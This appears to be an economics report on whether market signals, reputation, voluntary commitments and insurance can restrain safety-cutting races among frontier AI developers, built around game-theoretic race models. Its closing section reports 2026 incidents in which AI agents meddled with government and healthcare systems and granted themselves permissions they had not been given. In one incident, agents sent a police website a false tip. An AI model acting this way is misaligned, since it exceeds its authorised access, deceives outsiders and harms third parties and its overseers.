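# Can market signals restrain races in dangerous technologies without binding rules?

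## Why competitors cut precautions, and what might stop them

In the economics of technology, a race is a contest in which the reward for finishing first is large enough to tempt each competitor to trade precaution for speed. Economists have modelled such contests since the late 1970s, mostly for patents, where the usual concern is duplicated research. Hazardous technologies such as industrial chemicals, nuclear reactors and made-to-order DNA raise a worse problem, because a firm that skips a test can injure people outside the contest. The main case today is frontier AI, meaning models at or near the limit of current capability, which are trained by companies called frontier developers. That limit is moving fast. Dario Amodei, who heads the frontier developer Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models took only four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of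 code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Some of the harm from a carelessly made product falls on its buyers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles with potentially faulty brakes. A driver who hears about the brakes can buy a different car, but a pedestrian crossing the road has no purchase to withhold. Harm to people who neither make nor buy the product is called third-party harm, and AI already causes some of it. Software that scores defendants before trial, for example, is more likely to hurt the accused than the institution that bought it. A failure in a critical system could affect a large part of society.

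Askell and colleagues count three outside pressures on a firm to take care: market forces, liability law and regulation. Market forces depend on market signals, the observable acts or marks, such as safety certificates, by which a firm tells buyers, investors, insurers or rivals how careful it is. Regulation consists of binding rules, which are duties that law or treaty imposes whether or not the firm would have chosen them. Liability law, which lets injured people sue, is also binding because firms cannot opt out of it, but it lets each firm decide how careful to be and makes it pay damages afterwards. In this report's question, "without binding rules" therefore means without rules written for the technology, but with liability law still in place.

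A market rewards safety when buyers know how safe each product is and pay less for a dangerous one. Buyers of AI systems know little about how safe those systems are, and Askell and colleagues point out that the developers themselves find the risk hard to measure. Competition adds to the problem, because when one company cuts safety work to move faster, its rivals can expect to fall behind and so have a reason to cut theirs. All of them may end up in roughly the positions they started from, but with riskier products. Economists call this a collective action problem because each company prefers to cut precautions even though all of them would prefer that everyone hold back.

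Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces have together raised minimum safety standards in older industries. They also concede that being first may matter less than people assume, since late entrants can copy the leader's research and often do better. If that holds for AI, developers have much less reason to cut precautions.

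### The race as a game

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a small mathematical model to study the temptation to cut precautions. Two firms race to complete W development steps, and the first to finish wins a prize, B. If they finish together, they split it. In each round, a firm chooses to play safe, which costs a fixed sum and moves it one step forward, or unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it s steps (s > 1). The firms also share a small market income each round according to their speed.

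A firm that plays unsafe risks a disaster that would wipe out everything it has gained. The probability of a disaster is p_r if the firm plays unsafe in every round, and half that if it does so half the time.

When the finish is close, the prize is much larger than the income from individual rounds, and the model reduces to four numbers. The table shows a firm's average earnings over time, scaled so that two safe firms sharing the prize earn 1 each. An unsafe firm reaches the finish s times as fast, so it earns at s times the rate if it survives.

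| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Firm plays safe | 1 | 0 |
| Firm plays unsafe | 2s(1 - p_r) | s(1 - p_r) |

The first threshold compares two uniform worlds. If everyone is safe, each firm earns 1; if everyone is unsafe, each earns s(1 - p_r). The safe world is better for the competitors as a group when

p_r > 1 - 1/s.

What firms will actually do is a separate matter. Han and colleagues imagine a large population of competitors who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. Safe play wins out under this kind of imitation when it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which means adding up each row of the table: 1 + 0 must exceed 2s(1 - p_r) + s(1 - p_r). That gives the second threshold,

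p_r > 1 - 1/(3s).

The result is the same if some firms start out safe and then copy their rival's last move.

If s = 1.5, cutting corners makes a firm 50% faster, and the thresholds for p_r are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, competitors do better by taking the risk, and they do so. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone and warn that rules against risk-taking would make competitors worse off there. Above 0.78, the danger to the firm itself is enough to keep it careful. In the dilemma zone between them, competitors would all do better if they were all safe, but each has an incentive to be unsafe. At p_r = 0.6, for instance, two safe firms earn 1 each and two unsafe firms earn 0.6 each, but an unsafe firm with a safe rival earns 1.2.

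More competitors widen the zone. With five in the race, the lower threshold stays at 0.33 and the upper one rises to 0.94, because a larger field is more likely to include at least one firm that cuts corners and wins the prize. When the finish is distant, income from each round outweighs the prize, the speed advantage no longer affects the thresholds, and Han and colleagues find some conditions in which competitors are too cautious for their own good. The model's argument for restraint therefore applies to short races for big prizes.

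The upper threshold also depends on the assumption that firms imitate. If a firm could count on its rival to stay safe, it would do better to stay safe too once p_r passed 1 - 1/(2s), which is 0.67 here. Between 0.67 and 0.78, mutual care would last if it began, and the obstacle is a lack of trust. Against an unsafe rival, safe play earns nothing at any level of risk. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that favour cooperation, and these closely match the table. Four concern its cells: a high return when everyone is careful, a small loss from being careful alone, a small gain from cheating on a careful rival, and a heavy loss when everyone cheats. The fifth is each firm's confidence that its rivals will be careful, which is its guess about which column it is in.

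*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a different model. Two firms watch each other and can adjust their speed at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms race when the hazard is low, but racing cannot last when it is high. In the middle range, either racing or mutual restraint can last, so self-interested firms can sometimes slow down without government intervention. Restraint is harder when a firm can hide new capabilities for a while, because it can build a lead before its rival reacts.

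In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online to play a version of the game in pairs, each as a company. Unsafe play advanced a company 1.5 steps a round. Participants who played unsafe throughout and then won or tied had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything, depending on their group. The two-firm thresholds place these risks in the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones respectively, so players should take much more care at 90 per cent than at 60. The researchers had preregistered a similar prediction, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups.

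Unsafe play was instead associated with a rival's unsafe move in the previous round and, less consistently, with falling behind. These patterns came from exploratory analysis after the main hypotheses had failed, and a short online game is very different from corporate decision-making. Still, the null result is a reason to treat 0.78 as an illustration of how the incentives work rather than a forecast of the point at which firms will become careful.

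### The people outside the race

The table counts only the competitors' welfare. Han and colleagues test a "collective" risk, in which an unsafe firm's disaster also destroys some or all of its safe rival's earnings. In a short race this does not change the thresholds, because a safe firm facing an unsafe one was not going to win the prize and so has almost nothing to lose. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, too, firms count only their own lost profits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to artificial general intelligence, reaches a starker result, in which a catastrophe that all the racers would share cancels out of the conditions that determine when each one moves.

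Outsiders can be added with one more term. This step is an extension of the model and does not come from Han and colleagues. Suppose that a disaster, besides destroying the risk-taker's prize, costs people outside the race d times as much as that prize was worth. The all-safe world is still worth 1. The all-unsafe world is now worth s(1 - p_r) less a further s × p_r × d for the damage outside. Safe play is then better for everyone taken together when

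p_r > (1 - 1/s)/(1 + d).

With s = 1.5 and d = 5, the lower threshold falls from 0.33 to about 0.06. The upper threshold stays at 0.78 because the firms' own earnings have not changed, so the dilemma zone now runs from about 0.06 to 0.78. Most of what looked like an innovation zone now falls in this range, where competitors gain by taking a risk and other people bear the harm.

The figure of 5 is only an example, and the result also depends on how much outsiders would gain from the technology arriving early. If a success brought them benefits worth five times the prize, with the same possible loss, the lower threshold would be about 0.18. Nobody knows the right multiples for frontier AI, but the larger the outside damage is relative to the outside benefit, the less reliably a firm's fear of losing its own prize indicates whether it is being careful enough.

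The model also puts careful firms at a disadvantage through the simplifying assumption that when a reckless firm fails, the prize disappears and its safe rival gets nothing. If the safe firm received the whole prize instead, the upper threshold for s = 1.5 would drop from 0.78 to about 0.54. A market therefore restrains the race to some extent by itself if it survives the leader's accident and customers then turn to careful firms. An accident that discredits the whole industry, or causes greater harm, removes that reward.

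*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of three AI companies to separate how much of the problem comes from the prize and how much from harm that firms do not have to count. Each company bears only part of the hazard that its own speed adds, and arriving earlier improves its chance of commercial leadership. When the companies in the model race, they get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, they would take 69 months, and the probability would fall to 4.1 per cent.

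Those inputs are scenario judgments, several of them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan fitted the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The resulting numbers are therefore not estimates of actual risk. The split between the two causes is more useful. Averaged over the two orders of removing them, the contest for the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the gap in catastrophe probability, or 44 per cent if full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk instead. Making the companies bear the hazard they impose on one another would therefore leave much of the race in place. Gan, too, omits losses outside the industry and benefits to customers.

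Four restraints work through markets and promises, and each would have to change a particular number in the game. Reputation would have to shrink the prize for a careless winner by driving away customers, investors or staff; at s = 1.5 and p_r = 0.6, the careless firm would have to lose about 44 per cent of the prize before imitation favoured safe play. Certification would have to make care visible early enough to affect who gets the prize. Han and colleagues include a chance of catching unsafe play, but a firm that is caught loses only that round's income, which in a short race is too little to move either threshold. Insurers would have to charge the firm beforehand for the damage it might do to outsiders. With d = 5, a premium that covered this damage in full would lower the upper threshold from 0.78 to about 0.13. Voluntary commitments, which are public safety promises that no law requires,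 would have to give each firm grounds to expect care from its rivals, or else penalise firms that break them. In the follow-up model by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, promise-breakers lose speed. A promise by one company alone does much less; in Gan's model, its rivals slow only part of the way.

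## When a safety signal can be believed

A careful company earns nothing extra for its care unless other people can recognise it. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), using the example of second-hand cars. The seller knows whether a car is sound and the buyer does not, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of sound cars find that price too low and keep their cars, which lowers the average quality of those on sale and then the price. In the worst case, only bad cars remain on sale.

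Careful AI developers could face the same problem. Suppose customers would pay 10 for a system if they knew its maker was careful, and 6 if they knew its maker was careless. If a quarter of the systems on offer come from careful makers, customers who can't tell them apart will pay at most 7. A company that spends 7.5 to make a careful system loses money at that price, so it must leave the market or cut its precautions. Once the careful systems are gone, the price settles at 6, even though customers would have paid enough to cover the cost of care.

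The careful company could announce that it is careful, but so could a careless one. Michael Spence's "Job Market Signaling" (1973) explains when an act does convey information. Employers cannot see ability directly, but if able people find a degree easier to earn, the degree can identify them, even if the course taught them nothing useful. Likewise, a safety signal is a separating signal if the reward for sending it is more than it costs careful firms but less than it costs careless ones, so that only careful firms find it worth sending.

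### What the signal has to cost

Take a demanding safety standard. Compliance costs a careful firm 2, because it already runs most of the required tests, and a careless firm 6, because it would have to do all the work it had skipped. Customers who believe the signal raise their price from 6 to 10, so the signal earns 4. The careful firm comes out 2 ahead by complying, and the careless firm would end up 2 behind. Only the careful firm complies, and customers are right to believe it. In general, a signal separates when

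cost to a careful firm < reward < cost to a careless firm.

Now suppose that compliance also takes time, and that in a race the lost time costs each firm 3. Complying then costs the careful firm 5 and the careless firm 9, so neither complies for a reward of 4. The gap between their costs is unchanged, so the standard would separate the firms again if the reward lay between 5 and 9. If the reward stayed at 4, the standard would separate them if the delay cost less than 2.

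How much a company loses by delaying depends largely on what its rivals do. In Gan's three-company model, only differences in arrival dates affect who wins the commercial prize. Under Gan's calibration, a company that stops alone for a three-month test lowers its chance of winning from 33 to about 29 per cent. If all three stop for the same test, their chances don't change. An industry can therefore lose little by sending a signal together, even when the loss would deter any one company from sending it alone. This brings back the collective action problem that the signal was supposed to solve.

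Even a signal that perfectly distinguishes careful firms from careless ones may not restrain anyone. In the example without delay, the careless firm still sells at 6 and develops at the same speed, and people outside the market whom its product injures are no better off. The signal restrains the race only if enough customers leave the careless firm to shrink its prize, or if the reward persuades the firm to change.

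A larger reward can bring about that change, but customers would no longer be able to use the signal to tell the two firms apart. If a believed signal earned 7, the careless firm would also pay its 6 and comply. Both firms would then run the tests, which is what an outsider wants. This assumes that the 6 pays for real tests and not convincing paperwork. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses "fakeability" for how easily a firm can send a signal without doing what it stands for. If faking the tests costs 3, both firms send the signal at a reward of 4, customers learn nothing from it, and the careless firm is as dangerous as before.

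Companies can also do real safety work without slowing the race. In an illustrative scenario, Gan tests a rule that makes every company devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 per cent. The companies respond by raising the share that goes to capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The safety work is still well worth having, because the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 per cent. But the faster capability research offsets part of the benefit, and a signal tied to safety spending would leave companies free to respond in the same way.

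### Four kinds of costly signal

International relations scholars have their own theory of signals, which starts from the problem that a government can bluff. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner apply it to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They define a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will suffer a political, reputational or financial loss if it backs down, and they distinguish four kinds by how the loss arises.

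| Kind of signal | How the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | It loses standing if it breaks a public commitment | A public promise to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | It pays at the start | Building large facilities for testing models |
| Installment costs | It goes on paying in future | Accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | It pays at the start but can recover the money, depending on how it behaves | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

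None of these four kinds guarantees that a careless firm would pay more than a careful one, as Spence's condition requires. A testing facility costs about the same whoever builds it, and a rich but careless developer could build one and rarely use it, so the building by itself mainly shows that its owner had the money. Reducible costs meet the condition better, because a company that inspects its models recovers some of its investment in interpretability, for instance by finding faults sooner, while a company that never looks recovers nothing. Installment costs give a careless firm repeated chances to stop paying, and outsiders could notice each time it did.

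Tying hands is the cheapest signal to send and the easiest to abuse. A promise costs almost nothing to make, so nearly all of its cost has to fall on those who break it. In the earlier example, a careless firm that promises to meet the standard can either comply at a cost of 6 or break its word and risk a penalty. If outsiders catch one breach in four, the penalty has to exceed 16 for the expected loss to outweigh a reward of 4. If they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 40. Whether a promise is believable therefore depends mostly on the chance of detection and the size of the penalty.

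According to CSET, the audience may also misread a signal. Companies may count costs differently from governments, and officials who lack the technical context may misjudge what a commitment involves. Openness can also conflict with privacy and security, since a developer that shows how it tests a dangerous model may reveal something about how to build one.

### What rivals learn from disclosure

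Rivals read the same disclosures that customers do, and knowing more about each other can make them less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can win by skimping on safety when μ is small.

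The last number, enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it does not care who wins. The table gives the probability of disaster for two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Enmity | μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Each team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
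| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The reason is clearest when everyone knows everything. Suppose the leading team is 0.3 ahead in capability and enmity is 0.6. If the leader chose full safety, the second team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.7, and would prefer that to losing. The leader therefore lowers its safety until the second team no longer gains by undercutting it, which happens at 0.5. To win from there, the second team would have to drop to 0.2, for an expected value of 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.5 × (1 - 0.6), which is also 0.2. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a close rival is less careful than one with a comfortable margin.

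Teams that know nothing about capabilities can't tell whether they have a narrow lead to defend or a deficit to make up, so they all choose the same level of safety. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Frontier developers today test their own models constantly, so the practical choice for them is between the last two columns, where disclosure has a smaller effect that can go in either direction. In the top row, most of the added danger comes from teams learning their own strength, and learning their rivals' adds about 8 percentage points. In the bottom row, where skimping on safety gives a large advantage and enmity is moderate, publishing everyone's capability makes the race safer. Weak teams that know only their own capability take large risks because they assume they are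 behind, while public information lets them see when nobody else is far ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion, that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because their firms can react to each other, whereas Armstrong's teams choose a safety level only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can in effect agree to advance no faster than safety knowledge does, and each can threaten to race forever if the other breaks the agreement. The threat deters a firm only if it expects its rival to find out soon, which is less likely when capabilities are hidden.

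With the profit, discount and safety-speed values from one of their examples, and an assumed constant hazard of 0.8 above the safety threshold, their formula gives keeping to the safe pace a value of 0.40 per unit of initial profit. Breaking away is worth 0.36 if the rival notices at once, and approaches 0.43 as the delay before the rival notices grows. The two options are worth the same when the delay is about as long as a racing firm would need to double its profit against a rival that stood still. With a longer delay, the agreement collapses. At lower hazards, restraint can fail even if detection is instant, while at high enough hazards restraint can last however long the delay.

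Disclosure therefore helps when rivals have an informal agreement to hold back, because news of a company's progress can reveal that it has broken the agreement. If they have no agreement, the leader mostly learns how little time it can spare for safety. Developers cannot easily publish evidence of their safety without revealing their progress, because a test showing how carefully a company handles a dangerous capability usually also shows that the company has it. Reports on precautions alone, such as safety staffing or data centre security, reveal less.

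Sharing research differs from reporting progress. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every company publishes its capability findings immediately. No company can then get ahead, and each company's research moves all of them towards the same danger, so they slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Real publication falls well short of this ideal because companies release findings late and withhold some, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

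Evidence on how people respond to such information is thin. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, every participant could see the rival's last move, progress and accumulated risk. Participants tended to play unsafely after their rival had done so, which suggests that people can copy visible lapses as readily as visible care. But no group played without the information, so the experiment cannot show whether disclosure made behaviour safer or riskier.

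### Promises with penalties

The commitment model of Han and colleagues lets firms use what they know about each other. Before the two-firm race begins, each firm can promise to play safe in every round, and the agreement takes effect only if both promise. Joining may carry a small cost. A firm that promises and then plays unsafe may lose speed as a penalty, while a firm that refuses to promise can take risks without punishment. The model has five strategies.

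| Strategy | Promises safety? | If both firms promised | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing partner | Yes | Plays safe and punishes a cheat | Plays unsafe |
| Lenient partner | Yes | Plays safe but never punishes | Plays unsafe |
| Cheat | Yes | Plays unsafe | Plays unsafe |
| Independent safe firm | No | Does not arise | Plays safe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Does not arise | Plays unsafe |

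In one version, the wronged partner punishes and gives up some of its own speed to do so. In the other, an outside institution punishes without any loss to either honest firm, so the list of strategies no longer includes a partner that punishes. As in the basic race, firms copy strategies that earn more. Han and colleagues simulate 100 firms that meet in pairs, with unsafe play 1.5 times as fast as safe play.

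With peer punishment, the dominant strategy depends on the risk of disaster. Open risk-takers dominate in the innovation zone, punishing partners in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and independent safe firms from the upper part of the dilemma zone onwards. Agreements therefore reduce unsafe play most at intermediate risk. At a risk of 0.6, firms play unsafe less often with agreements than without them under most strengths of punishment. At 0.75 and 0.9, firms mostly play safe with or without agreements.

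The partners succeed because they play safe only with firms that agree to do the same. At a risk of 0.6, two punishing partners earn 1 each on the scale used for the basic race. If a partner meets an open risk-taker, there is no agreement, both play unsafe, and each earns 0.6. The risk-taker would have earned 1.2 against a firm that is always safe. Over one meeting with each type, a partner earns 1.6 in total and a risk-taker earns 1.2, so firms that imitate the more successful type adopt the promise.

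A cheat gets around this protection by making a promise and then breaking it, so punishment has to stop the cheat. In the case that Han and colleagues call efficient, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher wins. In the inefficient case, punishment cuts the punisher's speed from 1 to 0, and the cheat wins at 0.5.

Leaving aside the small income from each round, this difference decides whether honest partners earn more than cheats at a risk of 0.6. With efficient punishment, an honest partner earns 2.4 in total against an even mix of partners and cheats, and a cheat earns 0.6. With inefficient punishment, each earns 1.0, so imitation no longer favours honesty. Consistent with this, Han and colleagues find that cheats survive in the population when punishment is inefficient. Lenient partners make matters worse, because they earn as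 much as punishers when everyone is honest but let a cheat they meet earn 1.2.

An institution removes the burden on the punisher, but its penalty must still be large enough. An honest firm advances one step a round, so a punished cheat stays ahead if its original speed exceeds 1 plus the penalty. A penalty of 0.5 leaves any cheat faster than 1.5 in the lead, while a penalty of 1 keeps cheats with speeds up to 2 from leading. Han and colleagues accordingly find that the smaller penalty gives weaker results in the dilemma zone. Both versions assume that every breach is discovered, which is optimistic for companies that do most of their work in private.

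The commitments in Han and colleagues' paper are "voluntary" in that firms are free to refuse them, but a firm that makes one and then breaks it faces a real sanction. The model gives no support to promises that a company can break without penalty. Han and colleagues suggest that the sanction could come from a legal contract or from damage to the firm's public reputation. In the abstract of the version published in 2022, they describe such commitments as closer to legally enforced regulation than to ordinary soft law, meaning standards that no court enforces.

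The freedom to refuse the agreement also looks less attractive when a disaster could harm people outside the race. Han and colleagues count it as an advantage that firms that openly take risks do well when the risk is low. At a risk of 0.2, two such firms earn 1.2 each instead of 1. If a disaster also caused other people losses of five times the prize, each firm's gamble would impose an expected loss of 1.5 on them, for a net total of -0.3 per firm. People outside the race are not party to the agreement and cannot punish a firm that never joined it.

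Han and colleagues also leave to later work the question of how well such agreements hold among more than two firms. If every firm has to sign before anyone is bound, a single refusal frees them all. If five firms were each independently 90 per cent likely to sign, they would reach an agreement only 59 per cent of the time. An agreement that could take effect without one of the firms would avoid that problem, but would leave its members racing against a rival that had promised nothing. Similarly, Gan's three companies cannot sustain a pledge on speed, because when all of them go at the pace that is best for the group, each gains by speeding up again.

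Recent extensions have added features but have not yet settled these points. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) models two players who can pay a fee to join an agreement on which technology to adopt, with a third party that may reward compliance as well as punish breaches. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) extends the race game to three to five companies, played by AI language models. The effect of adding competitors differed from one language model to the next. Some could reproduce the rules but failed to track the state of the race or miscalculated its payoffs, and presenting the same game differently could change their choices, so these simulated companies are a poor substitute for human subjects.

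Han and colleagues cite older laboratory experiments with people in which commitments increased cooperation, but in those games everyone knew which behaviour was best for the group. Developers of a new technology may not know whether they are in the dilemma zone. Fernández Domingos and Han tested neither promises nor penalties in their 2026 race experiment, and they name commitment, monitoring and liability among the things to try next.

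## Reputation with customers, investors and staff

Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a firm's public reputation could punish it for breaking a safety promise. This needs no contract or court, but it works only if outsiders see what the firm did, blame that firm rather than the whole industry, and have somewhere else to take their money or labour. When they leave, the firm must also lose more than it gained by moving faster.

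Everyday faults often set off this sequence. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) notes that public benchmarks already compare how often chatbots make things up, and that reviewers document errors in the code chatbots write. A dissatisfied subscriber can switch to another chatbot in minutes. Business customers have a harder choice because the effects of using a system throughout a company are hard to foresee. Trout works for a company that insures AI products but says it did not fund the research.

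Care against a rare catastrophe is much harder to observe, because careless firms usually avoid one too. Suppose a careless developer has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year and a careful one has a 0.2 per cent chance. After three years, 94 per cent of careless developers and 99.4 per cent of careful ones would still have clean records. A customer who initially saw a 50 per cent chance that a firm was careful should raise that to only 51 per cent after learning that its record was clean.

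Customers may also react too late. In the race game, a disaster wipes out everything the careless firm has earned, so customers who leave afterwards take nothing more from it. Reputation adds to deterrence only if people respond earlier, to careless conduct or to small accidents. In the earlier example with a 0.6 risk of disaster, the careless firm had to lose about 44 per cent of the prize on average to be deterred. If outsiders notice its carelessness half the time, it has to lose about 89 per cent of the prize each time they notice. If they notice less than 44 per cent of the time, even losing the whole prize is not enough to deter it.

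Firms respond to what their customers can see. Trout argues that spending money to prevent rare disasters doesn't reliably give a firm a competitive advantage, and that a start-up losing money fears falling behind its rivals more than an unlikely lawsuit. He cites press reports of developers rushing tests for dangerous capabilities, or running them only after release. He also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. When the survey's examples of safety research included work on common, smaller harms such as biased decisions, the same percentage wanted more priority but fewer chose "much more". Trout concludes that developers particularly neglect catastrophic risks. The survey supports that conclusion only indirectly, because it recorded opinions about research priorities.

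### Which victims can make a firm pay

Pollution offers a long record of harm to third parties. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) asked whether companies that broke environmental law lost more than they paid in legal penalties. The investor Mirova reports in its summary of the same title that the data cover 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148.

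The researchers used an event study, which compares the change in a company's share price around a piece of news with the change predicted from the wider market. They looked at the two days around the first press report. Any fall beyond that prediction, multiplied by the company's value, estimates what investors think the news will cost the company. The part of that loss not explained by fines, damages and clean-up costs is the reputational penalty, the profit that investors expect the company to lose because other people trust it less. If shares in a company worth $2 billion fell 1 per cent more than predicted, shareholders would lose $20 million. If legal and clean-up costs were expected to be $19 million, the reputational penalty would be about $1 million.

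Share prices fell by statistically significant amounts, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties and varied with their size. Karpoff and colleagues therefore concluded that legal penalties were the main discipline on firms. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. They also examined more recent violations, for which share prices fell by less and the average reputational penalty was again statistically insignificant.

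By contrast, Karpoff and Lott found in "The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud" (1993) that when companies cheated the people they did business with, lost reputation made up most of the cost to the companies, and legal penalties only a little. Cheated customers can stop buying from a company, but people who breathe a factory's smoke may not be buying anything from it.

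AI can harm a developer's customers or people outside the transaction. If a system gives a business customer bad answers, the fraud studies suggest that the developer would lose business. If a system breaks into a stranger's computer, the harm is more like pollution because it falls on an outsider, and the evidence gives little reason to expect a market penalty beyond what courts and regulators impose.

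Those legal penalties can be erratic. In an earlier working paper, *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999) could explain very little of why some violators paid more than others, and found no significant relationship between the penalty and the size of the firm. In a research summary, Wehrly sets out a rule from the economics of punishment that the expected total penalty for an illegal act should equal the act's cost to society. Erratic legal penalties matter under this rule because they have to make up the part of the total that reputational losses don't cover.

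The pollution studies are a limited guide to AI. An average over hundreds of violations is weak evidence of how customers would treat a company that caused one enormous disaster. Share prices also reflect only expected profits, so the method cannot detect disapproval that does not reduce those profits.

### When one accident discredits everyone

People who cannot judge individual products often judge the industry instead. According to Trout, a firm that takes few precautions can then benefit from its competitors' higher standards, which economists call free-riding. If one of five equal-sized firms spends 4 on a precaution that spares the industry an expected loss of 10, the industry as a whole gains, but the firm receives only 2 of the benefit, less than it spent.

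Trout worries most about an "AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the 1979 accident at a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Public and regulatory backlash to that accident, and to the one at Fukushima in 2011, damaged the American and Japanese nuclear industries and slowed their growth. Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. Together with Chernobyl, these accidents also strengthened anti-nuclear movements in Germany and Switzerland, which harmed operators there even though they had not run the plants that failed.

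When one firm's accident damages the whole industry's reputation, careful firms have a reason to watch careless ones, and American nuclear operators did set up a body to inspect one another. But all the firms also have a reason to keep quiet about problems. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damning information about both began to come out. Trout recounts that other nuclear plant owners pressed for a settlement to avoid more bad publicity, and the case ended abruptly out of court. Reputation can restrain a firm only if outsiders see what it does, and here fear for the industry's reputation made that harder.

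Trout argues by analogy, since no AI accident on that scale had occurred when he wrote. The comparison may overstate how far demand would fall. Electricity companies could build coal or gas plants instead of reactors, but a business that had reorganised its work around AI might have no convenient substitute. Regulators also caused part of the nuclear industry's losses, so its history, like the pollution studies, does not isolate the effect of reputation.

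### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents, which use software and websites to carry out tasks on their own, gave the public several reasons to distrust the companies that made them. In October, KSL described months of debate about leading companies' agents meddling with U.S. government websites, healthcare data and other targets. Throughout the year, companies had disclosed that their models were involved in cyberattacks. Anthropic's share prospectus listed incidents in which four AI models had accessed external systems during security tests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). Anthropic also revealed in October that its agents had sent a Philadelphia police website a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

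Anthropic published the most detailed accounts because it was about to sell shares to the public. The valuation below comes from Financial Express' *Anthropic's blockbuster IPO*, and the other figures come from The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. Second-quarter revenue is calculated from the reported growth rate.

| Anthropic in 2026 | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
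| Valuation | $965 billion (May) | About $1.5 trillion (18 November) |
| Quarterly revenue | About $11.5 billion (second quarter) | $16.96 billion (third quarter) |
| Annualised revenue | $71 billion (30 September) | $81 billion (31 October) |
| Customers worth at least $100,000 a year | More than 1,500 (end of 2025) | 11,900 (30 September) |

Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic offered, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX's record debut* reported. The company set the price at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78. Anthropic's market value was $1.75 trillion at the end of the first trading day, 19 November.

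Anthropic had plainly warned these investors in its prospectus. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* quotes the disclosure that models had been seen "granting themselves permissions they had not been given". Anthropic also warned that safety measures might slow it relative to its competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

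This evidence doesn't show how Anthropic would have done without the incidents. Its revenue grew by 47 per cent in a quarter, but might otherwise have grown by 60. Demand for the company's coding agent was surging, which could have hidden a sizeable loss of customers. Other leading developers had agent incidents too, so a customer who left Anthropic over its incidents would have struggled to find a frontier developer that had had none. Some customers may have trusted the company more because it disclosed the incidents itself.

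The timing also makes comparison harder, because the disclosures came throughout the year and there is no single date to compare before and after. In early October, Anthropic reportedly considered a valuation of around $2 trillion before settling for about $1.5 trillion. The lower figure could reflect a reputational penalty, but investors were also worried about the cost of AI infrastructure, and technology shares were dropping. An event study of the earlier incidents is impossible because Anthropic had no publicly traded shares until 19 November.

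As a rough check, Anthropic's valuation can stand in for the prize in the race game. A 44 per cent penalty would then mean that the company would have been worth about $2.7 trillion without the incidents, well above even the $2 trillion under discussion in October. The incidents may have cost Anthropic something, but probably not enough to change a racing firm's behaviour.

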